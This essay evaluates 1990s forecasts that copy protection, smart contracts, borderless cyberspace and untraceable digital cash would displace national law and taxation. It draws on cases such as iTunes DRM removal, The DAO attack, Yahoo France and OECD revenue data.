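Copy protection has a weakness that better encryption cannot remove. The buyer's device must unlock a song to play it, so the key has to be somewhere on the device, and the seller can only hide it. Steve Jobs, the head of Apple, explained this in an open letter, *Thoughts on Music*, when Apple was the largest seller of protected songs: "There is no theory of protecting content other than keeping secrets" (Jobs, 2007). People kept finding the secrets, and Apple kept replacing them.

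Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft forecast in 2002 that copy protection systems would fail. Their paper, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" to mean all the ways in which people share copies, from file-sharing programs to discs swapped between friends. It assumed that some users will always obtain any popular work in a form they can copy, that users will copy what interests them, and that fast connections link users to one another. Under these assumptions, once one skilled person unlocks a film, everybody else can download the unlocked copy without any skill. In *DarkNet* (2002), a post on the blog Freedom to Tinker, the computer scientist Ed Felten summed this up as "break once, infringe anywhere".

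Biddle and colleagues also argued that stronger copy protection would drive buyers away. An unprotected song from a shop is as useful as a pirated one, but a protected song is less useful because it will not play everywhere. They concluded that a seller would probably earn more without protection, and advised companies to compete with piracy on convenience and price.

The record companies took several years to agree. They required Apple to protect every song and could withdraw their whole catalogues if Apple failed to repair a breach within a few weeks. Yet by Jobs's figures, online shops sold fewer than 2 billion protected songs in 2006, while the same companies sold more than 20 billion songs on CDs with no protection. Jobs offered to drop copy protection at once if the companies allowed it. He had his own reason to blame them, since European critics were pressing Apple to let its songs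 play on rival devices, but his sales comparison was hard to rebut.

EMI was the first major record company to drop copy protection. Apple began selling EMI's songs without it in May 2007, for $1.29 each (Apple 2007), and the other three major record companies had followed by January 2009 (Apple, *Changes Coming to the iTunes Store*, 2009). Because the companies removed protection at different times, *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (Zhang 2014) could compare albums with and without it. The study found that removal raised digital sales by 10%. Lower-selling albums gained 30% and the best sellers gained nothing, perhaps because sharing helps people discover music they haven't heard on the radio. These results support the commercial forecast of Biddle and colleagues, at least for songs sold one at a time.

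### Where copy protection stayed

Film and television services, console and computer games, and most e-books from large publishers still use copy protection. It also returned to music with subscription streaming, where downloaded songs stop playing when the subscription ends. Stefik had described a similar system, in which membership certificates would open a catalogue to subscribers. Few subscribers object, because they don't expect to keep or resell what they stream.

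These systems leak, as Biddle and colleagues predicted, and new films and series reach pirate sites quickly. But leaky protection can still be worth paying for. William Volckmann (2024) studied Denuvo, a protection system for computer games, and estimated that a game loses about a fifth of its revenue on average if someone breaks the protection in its first week. A break after about twelve weeks costs the publisher almost nothing, because most sales have already happened. Delaying piracy is therefore enough for a product that earns most of its money early. Biddle and colleagues had also noted that DVDs sold far better than the industry had hoped despite weak protection.

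Copy protection also depended on law. The DMCA made it illegal to break a lock on a copyrighted work or to distribute tools for doing so. In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. Film studios sued a hacker magazine that had posted it and won the case, *Universal v. Reimerdes*, but the program spread anyway, and people printed its code on T-shirts. In *Copyright and Commerce*, Tarleton Gillespie argues that the courts in this case supported a whole set of commercial arrangements for selling culture, well beyond preventing copying. Geist (2009) remarked in *Apple Drops DRM For iTunes Music* that the music industry was still lobbying for laws to protect digital locks after its largest shop had given them up.

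The forecast that copy protection would give owners perfect control was wrong about the technology. It was partly right about behaviour, since viewers and subscribers accepted locks that people buying songs rejected. It was wrong about the law, as owners still rely mainly on copyright and another statute now protects the locks. Lessig's worry about fair use was partly right. Someone who wants a clip from a locked film for a lawful purpose may have to break the lock, which is often illegal in itself. Every three years American officials grant exemptions for uses such as teaching, so they now decide some questions of fair use that judges used to decide. Stefik gave no date for his forecast.

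### Content ID

YouTube's Content ID system came closer to replacing a legal procedure. Since 2007 large copyright owners have given YouTube reference copies of their works, and software compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, gathers statistics on its viewers or gives the owner the advertising income, depending on what the owner chose in advance. Content ID avoids the weakness of copy protection because the software runs on YouTube's own machines, where users cannot take it apart to extract a secret. Uploaders can still disguise a song by changing its pitch.

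By YouTube's own count, Content ID made 2.2 billion claims in 2024, more than 99% of copyright actions on the site. For over 90% of those claims, the copyright owner chose to leave the video up and earn money from it or track it. YouTube had paid owners $12 billion by the end of that year. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of claims and won most of those disputes. The low dispute rate may mean that the matches are usually right, or that uploaders don't know their rights or fear losing their accounts.

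For those billions of uploads, software has displaced the notice-and-takedown procedure, along with many licence negotiations that would have cost more than they were worth. Copyright law still gives owners their bargaining power and settles disputes that persist. Viacom, a media company, sued YouTube for $1 billion seven months before Content ID started, and owners can demand a share of advertising revenue only because the law would otherwise let them demand removal. An uploader who keeps objecting can force the owner to send a formal takedown notice and then to sue. Content ID therefore displaced one copyright procedure on one very large website, and only for the owners whom YouTube admits, while small creators still send notices.

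### Contracts that carry themselves out

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist with legal training, began writing about smart contracts in the mid-1990s. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (Raskin, 2017) defines them as agreements whose execution is automated, usually by computers. Szabo's simplest example was a vending machine, which takes a coin and releases a drink without either side having to trust the other. He also imagined a car bought on credit whose digital key would return to the bank if the buyer stopped paying. His aims were fairly modest. He wanted to make breaking a contract expensive and to reduce the cost of fraud, arbitration and enforcement.

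Blockchains provided a way to run self-executing contracts. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, and some blockchains, such as Ethereum, also store programs. All the computers run a program in the same way, so no single owner can stop it or alter its result. A lending program, for example, can hold a borrower's deposit and sell it as soon as its price falls too low, without a bank or a bailiff.

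Aaron Wright and Primavera De Filippi made the larger forecast in *Decentralized Blockchain Technology and the Rise of Lex Cryptographia* (2015). They expected smart contracts and organisations made of software to administer a new body of rules. As the technology spread, they wrote, governments and large companies could lose the ability to control people by existing means, and they wanted lawmakers to prepare for this. Many enthusiasts dropped the "could" and adopted Lessig's phrase "code is law" as a slogan, although he had meant it as a warning.

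### The attack on The DAO

The first large test was The DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), an investment fund that existed as a program on Ethereum. In spring 2016 investors put in about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth around $150 million, and received tokens for voting on what the fund should finance. According to the project's website, the code set the terms and no plain-language description could change them.

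A member who disagreed with the others could split off and take a share into a new fund. The program handled a split in this order:

1. It moved the member's share of the ether into the new fund.
2. It paid out any reward that it owed to the member.
3. It set the member's balance to zero.

On Ethereum, a member can be another program, which runs when it receives a payment. On 17 June 2016 an attacker used such a program to request another split each time it received the payment in step 2. The DAO had not yet reached step 3, so its records still showed the full balance, and it moved the same share again. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether this way, close to a third of the fund and worth at least $50 million. Programmers already knew of this kind of error, and swapping steps 2 and 3 would have prevented the theft.

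The next day somebody published an open letter signed "The Attacker". The writer called the flaw a feature, cited the website's own statement that the code set the terms, and concluded that the ether was now theirs. Nobody has shown that the attacker wrote the letter. The writer also threatened legal action against anyone who took the ether back, which seems inconsistent with claiming that code is the only law.

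The new fund's rules locked the stolen ether for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue. Some wanted to leave the ledger alone, because a ledger that people can rewrite whenever enough of them dislike a result offers no more certainty than a court. Others thought it absurd to reward a thief. In July ether holders voted online, with votes weighted by holdings. About 87% of the votes favoured moving the money to a program from which investors could reclaim it, though the voters owned only about a twentieth of all ether. On 20 July most of the computers running Ethereum switched to software that made the change. A minority kept the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still has the money.

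The vote decided the dispute in place of a court, but the attacker had no hearing and no right of appeal. In July 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American investment markets, concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities, so The DAO's organisers should have followed the ordinary rules for selling investments, but it brought no charges.

### "Code is law" in court

Mango Markets was an exchange and lending service that ran as a program on another blockchain, Solana. In October 2022 a trader, Avraham Eisenberg, used two accounts to sell himself contracts that would gain value if Mango's own token rose. He then bought the token heavily on other exchanges, and its price rose about thirteenfold within half an hour. Mango's program took its prices from those exchanges and treated his paper gains as real, so it let him borrow about $110 million in other currencies,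 which he withdrew.

Eisenberg said publicly that he had used the program as designed and that his trades were legal. After negotiations and a vote of Mango's token holders, he returned about $67 million and kept the rest. The company behind Mango later sued for the rest, arguing that it had agreed to the deal under duress, a defence from ordinary contract law. In April 2024 a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation.

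In May 2025 the judge overturned all of Eisenberg's convictions. He threw out the commodities charges because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, which requires a false statement. Mango had no terms of service and no rule against what Eisenberg did, so the jury had too little evidence that he had lied. This is the best result the "code is law" defence has had, but the judge reached it by applying an ordinary fraud statute. A defendant who manipulated prices on a service with a plain rule against it would be in a much weaker position.

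Tornado Cash, a set of programs on Ethereum, raised a different issue because nobody could switch it off. It pools many users' deposits and pays them out to new addresses, which hides where the money came from. In August 2022 the American Treasury banned Americans from using it, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered billions of dollars through it. A federal appeals court ruled against the Treasury in November 2024. It reasoned that the sanctions statute covers property, and that a program no one can alter, own or exclude others from is not property. The Treasury lifted the ban in March 2025, though Congress could still amend the statute.

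The developers of Tornado Cash did less well. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months for money laundering. It rejected his argument that the program ran by itself and held its makers responsible for it. Pertsev appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges. Two weeks later a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime. Under that standard, courts still have to decide what a programmer intended, as they do in other cases.

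Courts also apply contract law to automatic trades. In 2017 a fault on the Singapore currency exchange Quoine caused programs to trade ether at about 250 times its market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. The other trader sued, and in 2020 Singapore's highest court ruled that Quoine had broken its contract, since its terms said that completed trades were final. The judges asked what the programmer had known when writing the software to decide whether the trades were a mistake the law would correct. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, concluded in 2021 that existing contract law could accommodate smart contracts without new legislation.

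The forecast that smart contracts would replace contract law was partly right about the technology. These programs do hold deposits, pay out and sell collateral without an intermediary, but they also carry out errors in their code and depend on outside information, such as prices, that someone can falsify. The forecast was also partly right about behaviour. People use smart contracts widely to trade and lend digital currencies, but seldom for wages, rent or building work. A program cannot check physical facts, such as whether a roof leaks. The forecast was wrong that smart contracts would replace contract law. Wright and De Filippi gave no year, so its timing cannot be scored.

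In both areas, software took over tasks that need no judgement, such as matching recordings, counting plays, collecting fees and transferring money. Courts, regulators and, in one case, a vote of ether holders still decided who owned something, whether somebody had cheated, and who should bear the loss from a mistake. (Whether advanced AI can now make such judgements is a separate question.) Companies also relied on courts to protect the software itself, as the film studios did in the DVD case.

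## Activity without a place: the forecast that national law could not reach the internet

A Dutch court could sentence Alexey Pertsev because he was in the Netherlands. In the mid-1990s, several American writers forecast that this kind of power over people within a territory would be of little use against most online activity. *Law and Borders* (1996), by the lawyers David Johnson and David Post, gave the fullest version of the argument and used trademark law as its main example.

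### Four reasons for borders

Johnson and Post began by asking why legal borders usually follow physical ones. They gave four reasons, and argued that the internet was removing each of them:

- Power: a state can enforce its law because it controls the people and things in its territory. Online, messages enter a country undetected and in numbers too large for officials to inspect.
- Effects: most acts affect people nearby. A sign over Jones' Restaurant in Rio de Janeiro takes no customers from a Jones' Restaurant in Oslo. But a website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than a website in Belgium does.
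- Legitimacy: people who live under a law should have a say in making it. The users of a website may live anywhere, so no country's voters have a better claim than any other's to regulate it.
- Notice: a border tells travellers that the rules are about to change. Internet users cross borders without noticing, and often do not know where a site's computer is.

They expected governments to respond with filters that would fail, since a determined user could make a connection appear to come from somewhere else. They also saw a problem with claiming authority over foreign sites. Minnesota's attorney general had asserted that the state could regulate gambling on a foreign web page if a Minnesotan visited it. By the same reasoning, they wrote, Singapore or Iraq could regulate American companies, and every site would have to obey every country's law at once.

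Johnson and Post proposed that courts treat cyberspace as a separate place, with the screen and the password as its border. They expected its rules to come from the operators of online services, who could expel anyone who broke them, and from users, who could leave a service whose rules they disliked. They compared this to the medieval merchants' law that had also inspired Reidenberg. National courts would defer to the new rules unless these harmed the vital interests of outsiders. Johnson and Post accepted some uncomfortable results, such as Minnesota having no right to ban a fraudulent investment scheme on a web page in the Cayman Islands, even if Minnesotans were reading it.

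Barlow had published his *Declaration* in February 1996, in the week that President Clinton signed the ban on indecent speech online. The extracts that Boyle reprints rely on much the same premises as Johnson and Post, but without their qualifications. Barlow told governments that their concepts of property, expression and identity did not apply online, because they "are all based on matter, and there is no matter here". He said that people online would identify wrongs and deal with them under their own social contract. He denied that governments had any authority there, which went further than Johnson and Post's request that they hold back.

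Shapiro (1998), in *The Disappearance of Cyberspace and the Rise of Code*, objected to the idea that cyberspace was a separate place. People talking on the telephone do not think they have gone to another country, and the law handles threatening calls by adjusting harassment law. A fraudulent investment offer on a website takes money that people earned offline. Shapiro attributed the sense of being elsewhere to the small, difficult internet of the early 1990s, and correctly predicted that this feeling would fade as going online became ordinary.

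### Goldsmith's objection

In *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998), the law professor Jack Goldsmith made the most influential reply, arguing that the internet had not created the problem of several countries claiming authority over the same transaction. In 1993, for example, the Supreme Court had applied American competition law to insurers in London whose conduct was legal in England, because it affected buyers in the United States. Lawyers had long ago abandoned the idea that a single law must govern each transaction.

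Goldsmith also drew a distinction that Johnson and Post had overlooked. Some laws are defaults, which the parties to a contract can replace with their own terms. Others, such as criminal law and the rules on selling shares, are mandatory because they protect people who never agreed to the contract or who need protection from it. Self-government by online services suits the defaults, but it does little to protect an author whose book someone else uploads or a person libeled in a chat room they have never visited.

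He replied to the point about Singapore and Iraq that a country can claim authority over the whole world but can usually enforce its law only against people or assets within its reach. Most people who put up a website have no presence or assets in most countries, so they can ignore most foreign laws.

This seems to concede that a foreign site can escape the law by staying abroad. Goldsmith replied that a state can still act against people and equipment within its own borders. It can punish local users, require access providers to block sites, regulate local hardware and software, or stop banks from passing on payments. Some people will get around these measures, but he argued that a regulation can be imperfect and still effective. Some teenagers get into bars with fake identity cards, but the age limit still keeps most of them out.

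Both sides cited the CompuServe case. In December 1995 Bavarian officials threatened to prosecute CompuServe for carrying discussion groups that broke German pornography law. It could not block the groups in Germany alone, so it blocked them for its customers everywhere. Johnson and Post's side took this as proof that one country's law would spill over into all the others. Goldsmith pointed out that CompuServe then gave German customers software to block the groups themselves and began looking for a way to filter by country. He expected such tools to improve quickly.

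### Post's reply

Post (2002), in *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"*, accepted that one online sale is no harder for the law than one sale by mail. He objected that a rule that works for a thousand transactions may break down at a billion.

His example was a copyright case. In 1995 a critic of the Church of Scientology posted texts by its founder to an online discussion group. Netcom, an access provider, automatically copied the messages and passed them on, as thousands of other computers did. American law treated copying as infringement whether or not the copier knew about it, so Netcom and the owner of every other computer in the chain seemed to be liable. The judge refused to apply the rule this way because the result would have been unworkable.

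Post then asked readers to imagine a map with a light for every event that affects Singapore. In 1450 almost all the lights would be in or near Singapore. In 1950 they would be more scattered but would still show its outline. He argued that a map of online events in 2002 would show no outline. In his view, letting each state regulate whatever affects it had been tolerable when few acts crossed borders, but once nearly all did, people would constantly be subject to rules made by governments they had no part in choosing.

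He had no data for the map, and it probably exaggerates, since most people use sites in their own language and buy from shops that deliver to them. The Netcom case also supports the other side, because a national court adapted a national rule to the internet, and Congress wrote a similar rule into the DMCA three years later. But Goldsmith compared online disputes to plane crashes and multinational insurance claims, which are rare and involve parties who can afford lawyers. Post was right that a small website with readers in fifty countries is not in that position.

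### The French order against Yahoo

By the time Post replied, a French court had tested the claim that a website could not tell where its visitors were. In 2000 two French groups that fight anti-Semitism sued Yahoo because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. French criminal law forbids the public display of such items, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's case summary, *UEJF and LICRA v Yahoo Inc and Yahoo France*. In May the court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from the auctions. Yahoo answered that this was technically impossible.

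Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez appointed three experts, including Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols. They estimated that Yahoo could locate about 70% of French visitors from their IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet, and more if it asked the rest where they were. Out-Law News reported that Gomez told Yahoo to combine both methods with a check for any of ten keywords. The experts warned that skilled users could get round the filter, according to News on 6's *Yahoo! Ordered To Block French Users*. Gomez accepted this and in November gave Yahoo three months to comply. He also noted that Yahoo already showed French visitors advertisements in French, so it evidently knew where many of them were.

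In January 2001 Yahoo banned Nazi items from its auctions worldwide. It denied that the ruling was the reason, but the timing suggests that French law had changed what Americans could buy, the spillover Johnson and Post had warned about. Yahoo also sued in California to stop the French groups from enforcing the order there. Court documents collected by EFF show that a federal judge ruled for Yahoo in November 2001, and that an appeals court reversed the decision in August 2004 because the American courts had no jurisdiction over the French groups. A larger panel of judges dismissed the case in 2006, and the groups never collected a fine.

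Goldsmith and Tim Wu opened their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?* with this case. Kerr (2007) called the book a "countermanifesto" to the vision of Barlow and his fellow enthusiasts.

### Locating users and blocking sites

Geolocation, which Yahoo had called impossible, is now routine. Internet providers hold IP addresses in large blocks. Specialist firms use registration records and the time that signals take to travel to match each block to a place, and websites look up each visitor's address in the firms' databases. Much of the demand came from advertisers that wanted to reach local customers and film companies that wanted to sell the same film separately in each country.

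Johnson and Post said that tying online messages to physical places would be as futile as tying an atom to a bit. In American states that license online betting, apps now check the phone's location and refuse bets from outside the state. In 2006 Congress dealt with foreign gambling sites by forbidding payment companies to handle their transactions, as Goldsmith's argument would suggest. PartyGaming, a listed company and then the largest in online poker, stopped taking American customers the day the president signed the law. Some unlisted rivals kept taking them until prosecutors charged the companies' founders in 2011.

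China has gone furthest in controlling the internet. Goldsmith reported in 1998 that China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were already sending internet traffic through filtered central servers. In a speech in March 2000, President Clinton nevertheless wished China's government luck in the effort and compared it to nailing Jell-O to a wall.

Chinese internet traffic enters and leaves the country through a small number of gateways run by state-owned companies. Equipment there drops connections to banned addresses, gives false answers when a user's computer looks up the address of a banned site, cuts off connections that contain banned words, and tries to recognise VPN traffic. Chinese platforms must also register users under their real names and delete forbidden posts, or lose their licences. Facebook and Twitter have been unavailable without a VPN since 2009, and Google moved its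 search service out of mainland China in 2010.

Fewer people bother to evade internet filters than Johnson and Post assumed. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave students at two Beijing universities free tools for getting past China's filter. Nearly half did not use them, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. When the researchers also paid students to read foreign news, many continued after the payments ended, so a filter can work partly because people do not know the value of what it blocks.

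Johnson and Post's forecast excluded countries that did not hope to take part in global commerce. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and became the world's largest exporter in 2009 while filtering the internet.

### Conflicting orders

Goldsmith's argument implies that a state is weak against a company with no local staff or assets. Brazil tested this in 2024. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, had ordered the social network X to block accounts that he said were spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused, closed its Brazilian office in August and did not appoint a legal representative, as Brazilian law requires. On 30 August Moraes ordered access providers to block X and set a fine of 50,000 reais a day for anyone who reached it through a VPN. He also took money for X's fines from Starlink, a satellite internet company in which X's owner, Elon Musk,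 had a large stake. Lawyers criticised the use of one company's money for another's fines. In October X paid the fines, blocked the accounts and named a representative, and Moraes lifted the ban. Closing the office had not protected X, because it still wanted Brazilian users and could reach them only through Brazilian networks. A state with fewer users would have had less leverage.

The European Union can influence firms without blocking them. It applies its rules to companies that serve people in Europe, wherever those companies are based, and its Digital Services Act of 2022 allows it to fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Some firms adopt European rules everywhere because running two versions of a service costs more, a pattern the law professor Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". Others separate their users by location, as the *Los Angeles Times* did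 when it blocked European readers as the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018.

In 2019 the EU's highest court held that when Google has to remove a search result about someone under EU law, it need not remove it for searchers outside Europe. Nine days later the court held that EU law did not prevent an Austrian court from ordering Facebook to delete, worldwide, an insult to a politician. Worldwide orders therefore remain possible, and they are the clearest case of one country's judges deciding what people elsewhere may read.

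Britain's Online Safety Act, whose main duties took effect in 2025, covers foreign services with significant numbers of British users. Ofcom, the regulator, estimates that more than 100,000 services fall under it, which supports Post's point about scale. One of them is 4chan, an American message board with no British office. In August 2025, 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington, arguing that the American constitution protects them from British orders. Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 that October for ignoring requests for information and about £500,000 more in March 2026, mostly for having no age checks. 4chan's lawyer said it would not pay. Ofcom can still ask a British court to order payment companies, advertisers and internet providers to stop dealing with a site, so the Act provides the indirect methods that Goldsmith described. Some smaller foreign sites have avoided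 the Act by blocking British visitors.

American officials have joined these disputes. In August 2025 the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, warned technology companies that censoring Americans or weakening their security to satisfy British or European rules might break American law. In December the State Department barred a former European commissioner and four campaigners from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. A large company can usually give each country its own version of a service, but this does not solve the problem when one government objects to the company obeying another.

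*Revisiting Barlow's Misplaced Optimism*, by Edelman, argues from American cases that "everyone is somewhere". Courts closed Napster, parents got refunds for games and virtual goods their children had bought, and police raids in several countries reduced fake technical-support calls. Edelman was a lawyer in some of the refund cases and naturally thinks well of them, but the outcomes are on record. Some offenders still escape, and he asks whether taxpayers in India or Russia would want to pay their police to catch a hacker whose victims are in America. The long record of Russian ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment, suggests they would not. American prosecutors have charged many gang members, but most of those arrested had travelled abroad.

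Johnson and Post were partly right about the technology. Messages cross borders freely and users can disguise their location, but sites can locate most visitors and states can block most sites. They were also partly right about behaviour, since determined people evade controls, though many users never try. They were wrong to conclude that national law could not govern online activity, and Barlow was wrong to claim that governments had no methods of enforcement to fear. Neither text gave a date for its forecast. The claim that national regulation would be illegitimate is a moral one and cannot be scored as a forecast, but the worldwide orders show why some people still defend it.

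### Rules without a state

The other half of Johnson and Post's forecast, that the internet would develop its own law, has held up better. Large platforms now write rules for billions of people and expel those who break them, displacing courts in the way Cohn described.

Johnson and Post also thought these rules would be fairer than a state's because users could leave so easily. Leaving was much easier among the many small discussion groups of 1996 than it is now. Edelman notes that the head of the largest social network could not name a viable alternative to it when Congress asked. Users who quit also leave their contacts behind.

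In *Internet Utopianism and the Practical Inevitability of Law*, Cohen concludes that the *Declaration* came true in a way Barlow did not intend, because the laws that have lost their force online include those that protect users' rights, such as free expression. Cohen partly blames early enthusiasts, who treated calls for privacy law as attacks on openness and so helped companies build businesses on personal data. The essay is a broad survey and does not measure how much these protections have weakened. The EU has since required platforms to explain why they remove a post and to hear complaints.

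National law also helped create this private power. The 1996 act that provoked Barlow's *Declaration* also contained Section 230, which frees American online services from most liability for what their users say and lets them remove posts as they see fit. In *The Regulated End of Internet Law*, Marsden (2020) argues that the internet was never a lawless zone. He describes three views that people held in 1997: the internet community should regulate itself, the state should regulate the internet as it did broadcasting and newspapers, or state regulation was inevitable but should stay flexible. Marsden thinks the third view is winning in the form of co-regulation, in which companies write and run their own rules under a public regulator. Britain and the EU have largely taken this approach.

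Domain names are the best evidence for the forecast. Johnson and Post wanted a worldwide authority, independent of any country, to settle disputes over names such as those ending in .com. In 1998 the American government began handing the system to ICANN, a non-profit company in California, and in 1999 ICANN adopted a dispute policy that everyone who registers a .com name must accept by contract. To win a name, a trademark owner has to prove three things:

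1. The name is identical or confusingly similar to the owner's trademark.
2. The person who registered it has no right or legitimate interest in it.
3. That person registered it and is using it in bad faith, for example to sell it to the trademark owner at a high price.

One or three panellists decide the case from written arguments, usually within about two months. They can cancel the domain name or transfer it but cannot award damages. The registrar that handled the name's registration carries out the decision, so the winner needs no court or police to enforce it. WIPO, the largest of the organisations that run these cases, receives more than 6,000 a year, many between parties in different countries.

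This is non-state law much as Johnson and Post imagined it, but it depends on states in several ways. The trademarks come from national law. The policy grew out of a report that WIPO, an intergovernmental body, wrote at the American government's request. A registrant who loses has ten working days to stop the transfer by going to court. A 1999 American law also lets a trademark owner sue over a domain name where the name's registry is located, if the registrant is beyond the reach of American courts. The registry for .com is in Virginia, so a federal court there can take a .com name away from someone who has never been to the United States.

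## Income without a trace: the forecast that taxes would become uncollectable

In the mid-1990s several writers forecast that online income would leave no record, so tax offices would not know who had earned it. For .com names, by contrast, a registry in Virginia lists who holds each one, which lets a court there take a name away.

### The man with the laptop

Bill Frezza, a co-founder of the campaign group DigitaLiberty, made an early version of this forecast, preserved by Elon University, in December 1994. He wrote that encryption would leave tax authorities as "impotent" as the Atlantic had left King George. He expected enforcement of American income tax to end soon after people began earning their incomes online.

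In June 1995, Stewart Brand, founder of the early online community the WELL, said on American television that if everybody had strong encryption and much financial business moved to the internet, governments could no longer track or tax transactions. According to Elon University, he thought property taxes might then rise and sales taxes disappear.

William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of The Times, put numbers on the forecast in a December 1996 column for the paper, *When tax revenues slip through the Net*. He wrote that the tax take in most countries would probably fall from "around the French level of 50 per cent" of GDP to about 20%, the level he gave for Hong Kong. His working assumption was that rising welfare costs would collide with the shrinking tax base between 2005 and 2010, and that governments might have to cut spending by about a third. He called the direction of change unmistakable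 but was less sure of its timing and scale.

The following year *The Sovereign Individual*, by the American investment writer James Dale Davidson and Rees-Mogg (1997), forecast that governments' capacity to tax would fall by 50% to 70%. That range matches the column's fall from 50 to 20, which is 60%. The book was bolder about dates, predicting that soon after 2000 anyone still paying income tax at 1997 rates would be doing so by choice, and that by 2025 there would be a vast untaxed online economy. Davidson and Rees-Mogg compared taxpayers to cows that the state had kept in a field for milking, and said the cows would soon have wings.

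They supported this with a compound interest calculation. The top 1% of American taxpayers paid an average of about $125,000 a year in federal income tax. Forty years of those payments, invested at 10%, would grow to about $55 million. They asked who would refuse to move to Bermuda for that much.

The Economist's 1997 leading article *The disappearing taxpayer* was more careful. It said that electronic commerce and globalisation could one day substantially reduce a country's revenue, but that the full effect was some way off. Before then, governments would have to cut taxes on the firms and skilled workers who could most easily leave, and raise them on unskilled workers, who could not. It advised governments to tax consumption and property more heavily, because even people with hidden incomes have to spend them.

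In 2000 Vito Tanzi, who ran the International Monetary Fund's fiscal department for twenty years, warned that "fiscal termites" could erode tax systems slowly and out of sight, but he gave no date for a collapse. The termites included electronic commerce, electronic money, trade between branches of the same company, and tax havens.

### No intermediary, no reporting

Rees-Mogg took the argument from a lecture by Michael Karlin, an American tax lawyer. Countries tax the people who live in them and the income that arises in them. Both rules depend on someone reporting transactions to the tax office, usually an intermediary such as a bank, broker or distributor. Karlin expected the internet to let buyers and sellers deal with each other directly, and Rees-Mogg summarised the result as "No intermediary, no reporting".

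Even a visible transaction might be taxable only in another country. In the 1940s an American court ruled that the United States could not tax the income a radio station in Mexico earned from advertisements it broadcast to Texas, because the income arose where the station transmitted. Karlin thought the same rule should apply to internet advertising, which would let a website earn its income in whichever country taxed it least.

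The point about intermediaries was sound. Tanzi (2019), in *Fiscal Resilience*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, explains that taxes in today's rich countries stayed below 12% or 13% of GDP until the start of the twentieth century, partly because governments could not see what people in small, informal businesses earned. Industrialisation concentrated income and sales in large firms, which made both much easier to tax. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that people misreport about 1% of income when an employer reports it and withholds the tax, and about 55% of income that nobody else reports. If everyone had become self-employed and dealt directly with customers, governments might well have lost most of their income tax.

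Davidson and Rees-Mogg's argument then turned to encryption. They quoted a colleague, James Bennett, who expected offshore banks to communicate by encrypted email and to identify accounts by codes instead of names, so that even a mole inside the bank could not identify the depositors. But encryption protects a message from people who intercept it, and tax offices had mostly learned about income from the people at either end of a payment. A bank can still report a customer whose connection to it is encrypted.

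The last step was digital cash, which would remove the bank's knowledge too. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected people soon to pay for almost everything online with anonymous digital money that no government issued. The cryptographer David Chaum had already designed anonymous money and founded a company, DigiCash, to sell it. His method works like this:

1. The customer's computer picks a long random serial number for a coin and disguises it by multiplying it by a secret factor.
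2. The bank signs the disguised number with its private key and takes the coin's value from the customer's account.
3. The customer's computer divides out the factor, which leaves a valid signature on a serial number the bank has never seen.
4. The customer pays a shop with the coin. The shop sends it to the bank, which checks the signature, confirms that nobody has spent that serial number before, and pays the shop.

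The bank has a public key (*n*, *e*) and a private key *d*. The customer sends *m·r^e*, where *m* is the serial number and *r* is a secret number. The bank returns *(m·r^e)^d*, which equals *m^d·r*, and the customer divides by *r* to get the signature *m^d*. All arithmetic is modulo *n*.

With Chaum's digital cash, the bank cannot tell which customer spent a coin, but it sees how much each shop takes in. The system therefore hid what people spent but not what they earned, and evading income tax requires hiding earnings. Chaum's company, DigiCash, went bankrupt in 1998, while online shoppers used credit cards, which record both buyer and seller.

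### What happened to revenue

The best data come from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. Its averages treat each member equally, whatever its size. These figures, as percentages of GDP, are from OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025):

| Tax | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All taxes | 30.8 | 32.9 | 31.5 | 33.7 |
| Personal income tax | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
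| Social security contributions | 7.1 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Corporate income tax | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Goods and services | 9.9 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Property | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

In 2024 the average for all taxes reached 34.1%, the highest on record.

Rees-Mogg started from a figure of 50%, which he acknowledged was the French level, and most countries were well below it. The OECD's figure for France in 2000 was only 43.7%, so he was probably counting all government income and not only taxes. The Economist seems to have done the same, putting Sweden at 60% when the OECD's figure for 2000 is 50%.

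Read literally, the forecast implies that tax revenue in most countries would end up at about 20% of GDP. In 2024, Mexico and Colombia were the only OECD countries below 20%, and both had risen since 2000, Mexico from 10.9% to 18.3% and Colombia from 15.7% to 19.9%. France was at 43.5%, a level that had changed by only 0.2 points since 2000, while the forecast required a drop of more than 20 points.

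The other reading is that taxes would fall by 60% from their starting level. That would have taken the OECD average from 32.9% to about 13%, roughly the level Tanzi gives for the period before industrialisation made income easy to tax. The 50% to 70% range in *The Sovereign Individual* would give an average between 10% and 16%. The actual average in 2010, the last year of Rees-Mogg's window, was 31.5%.

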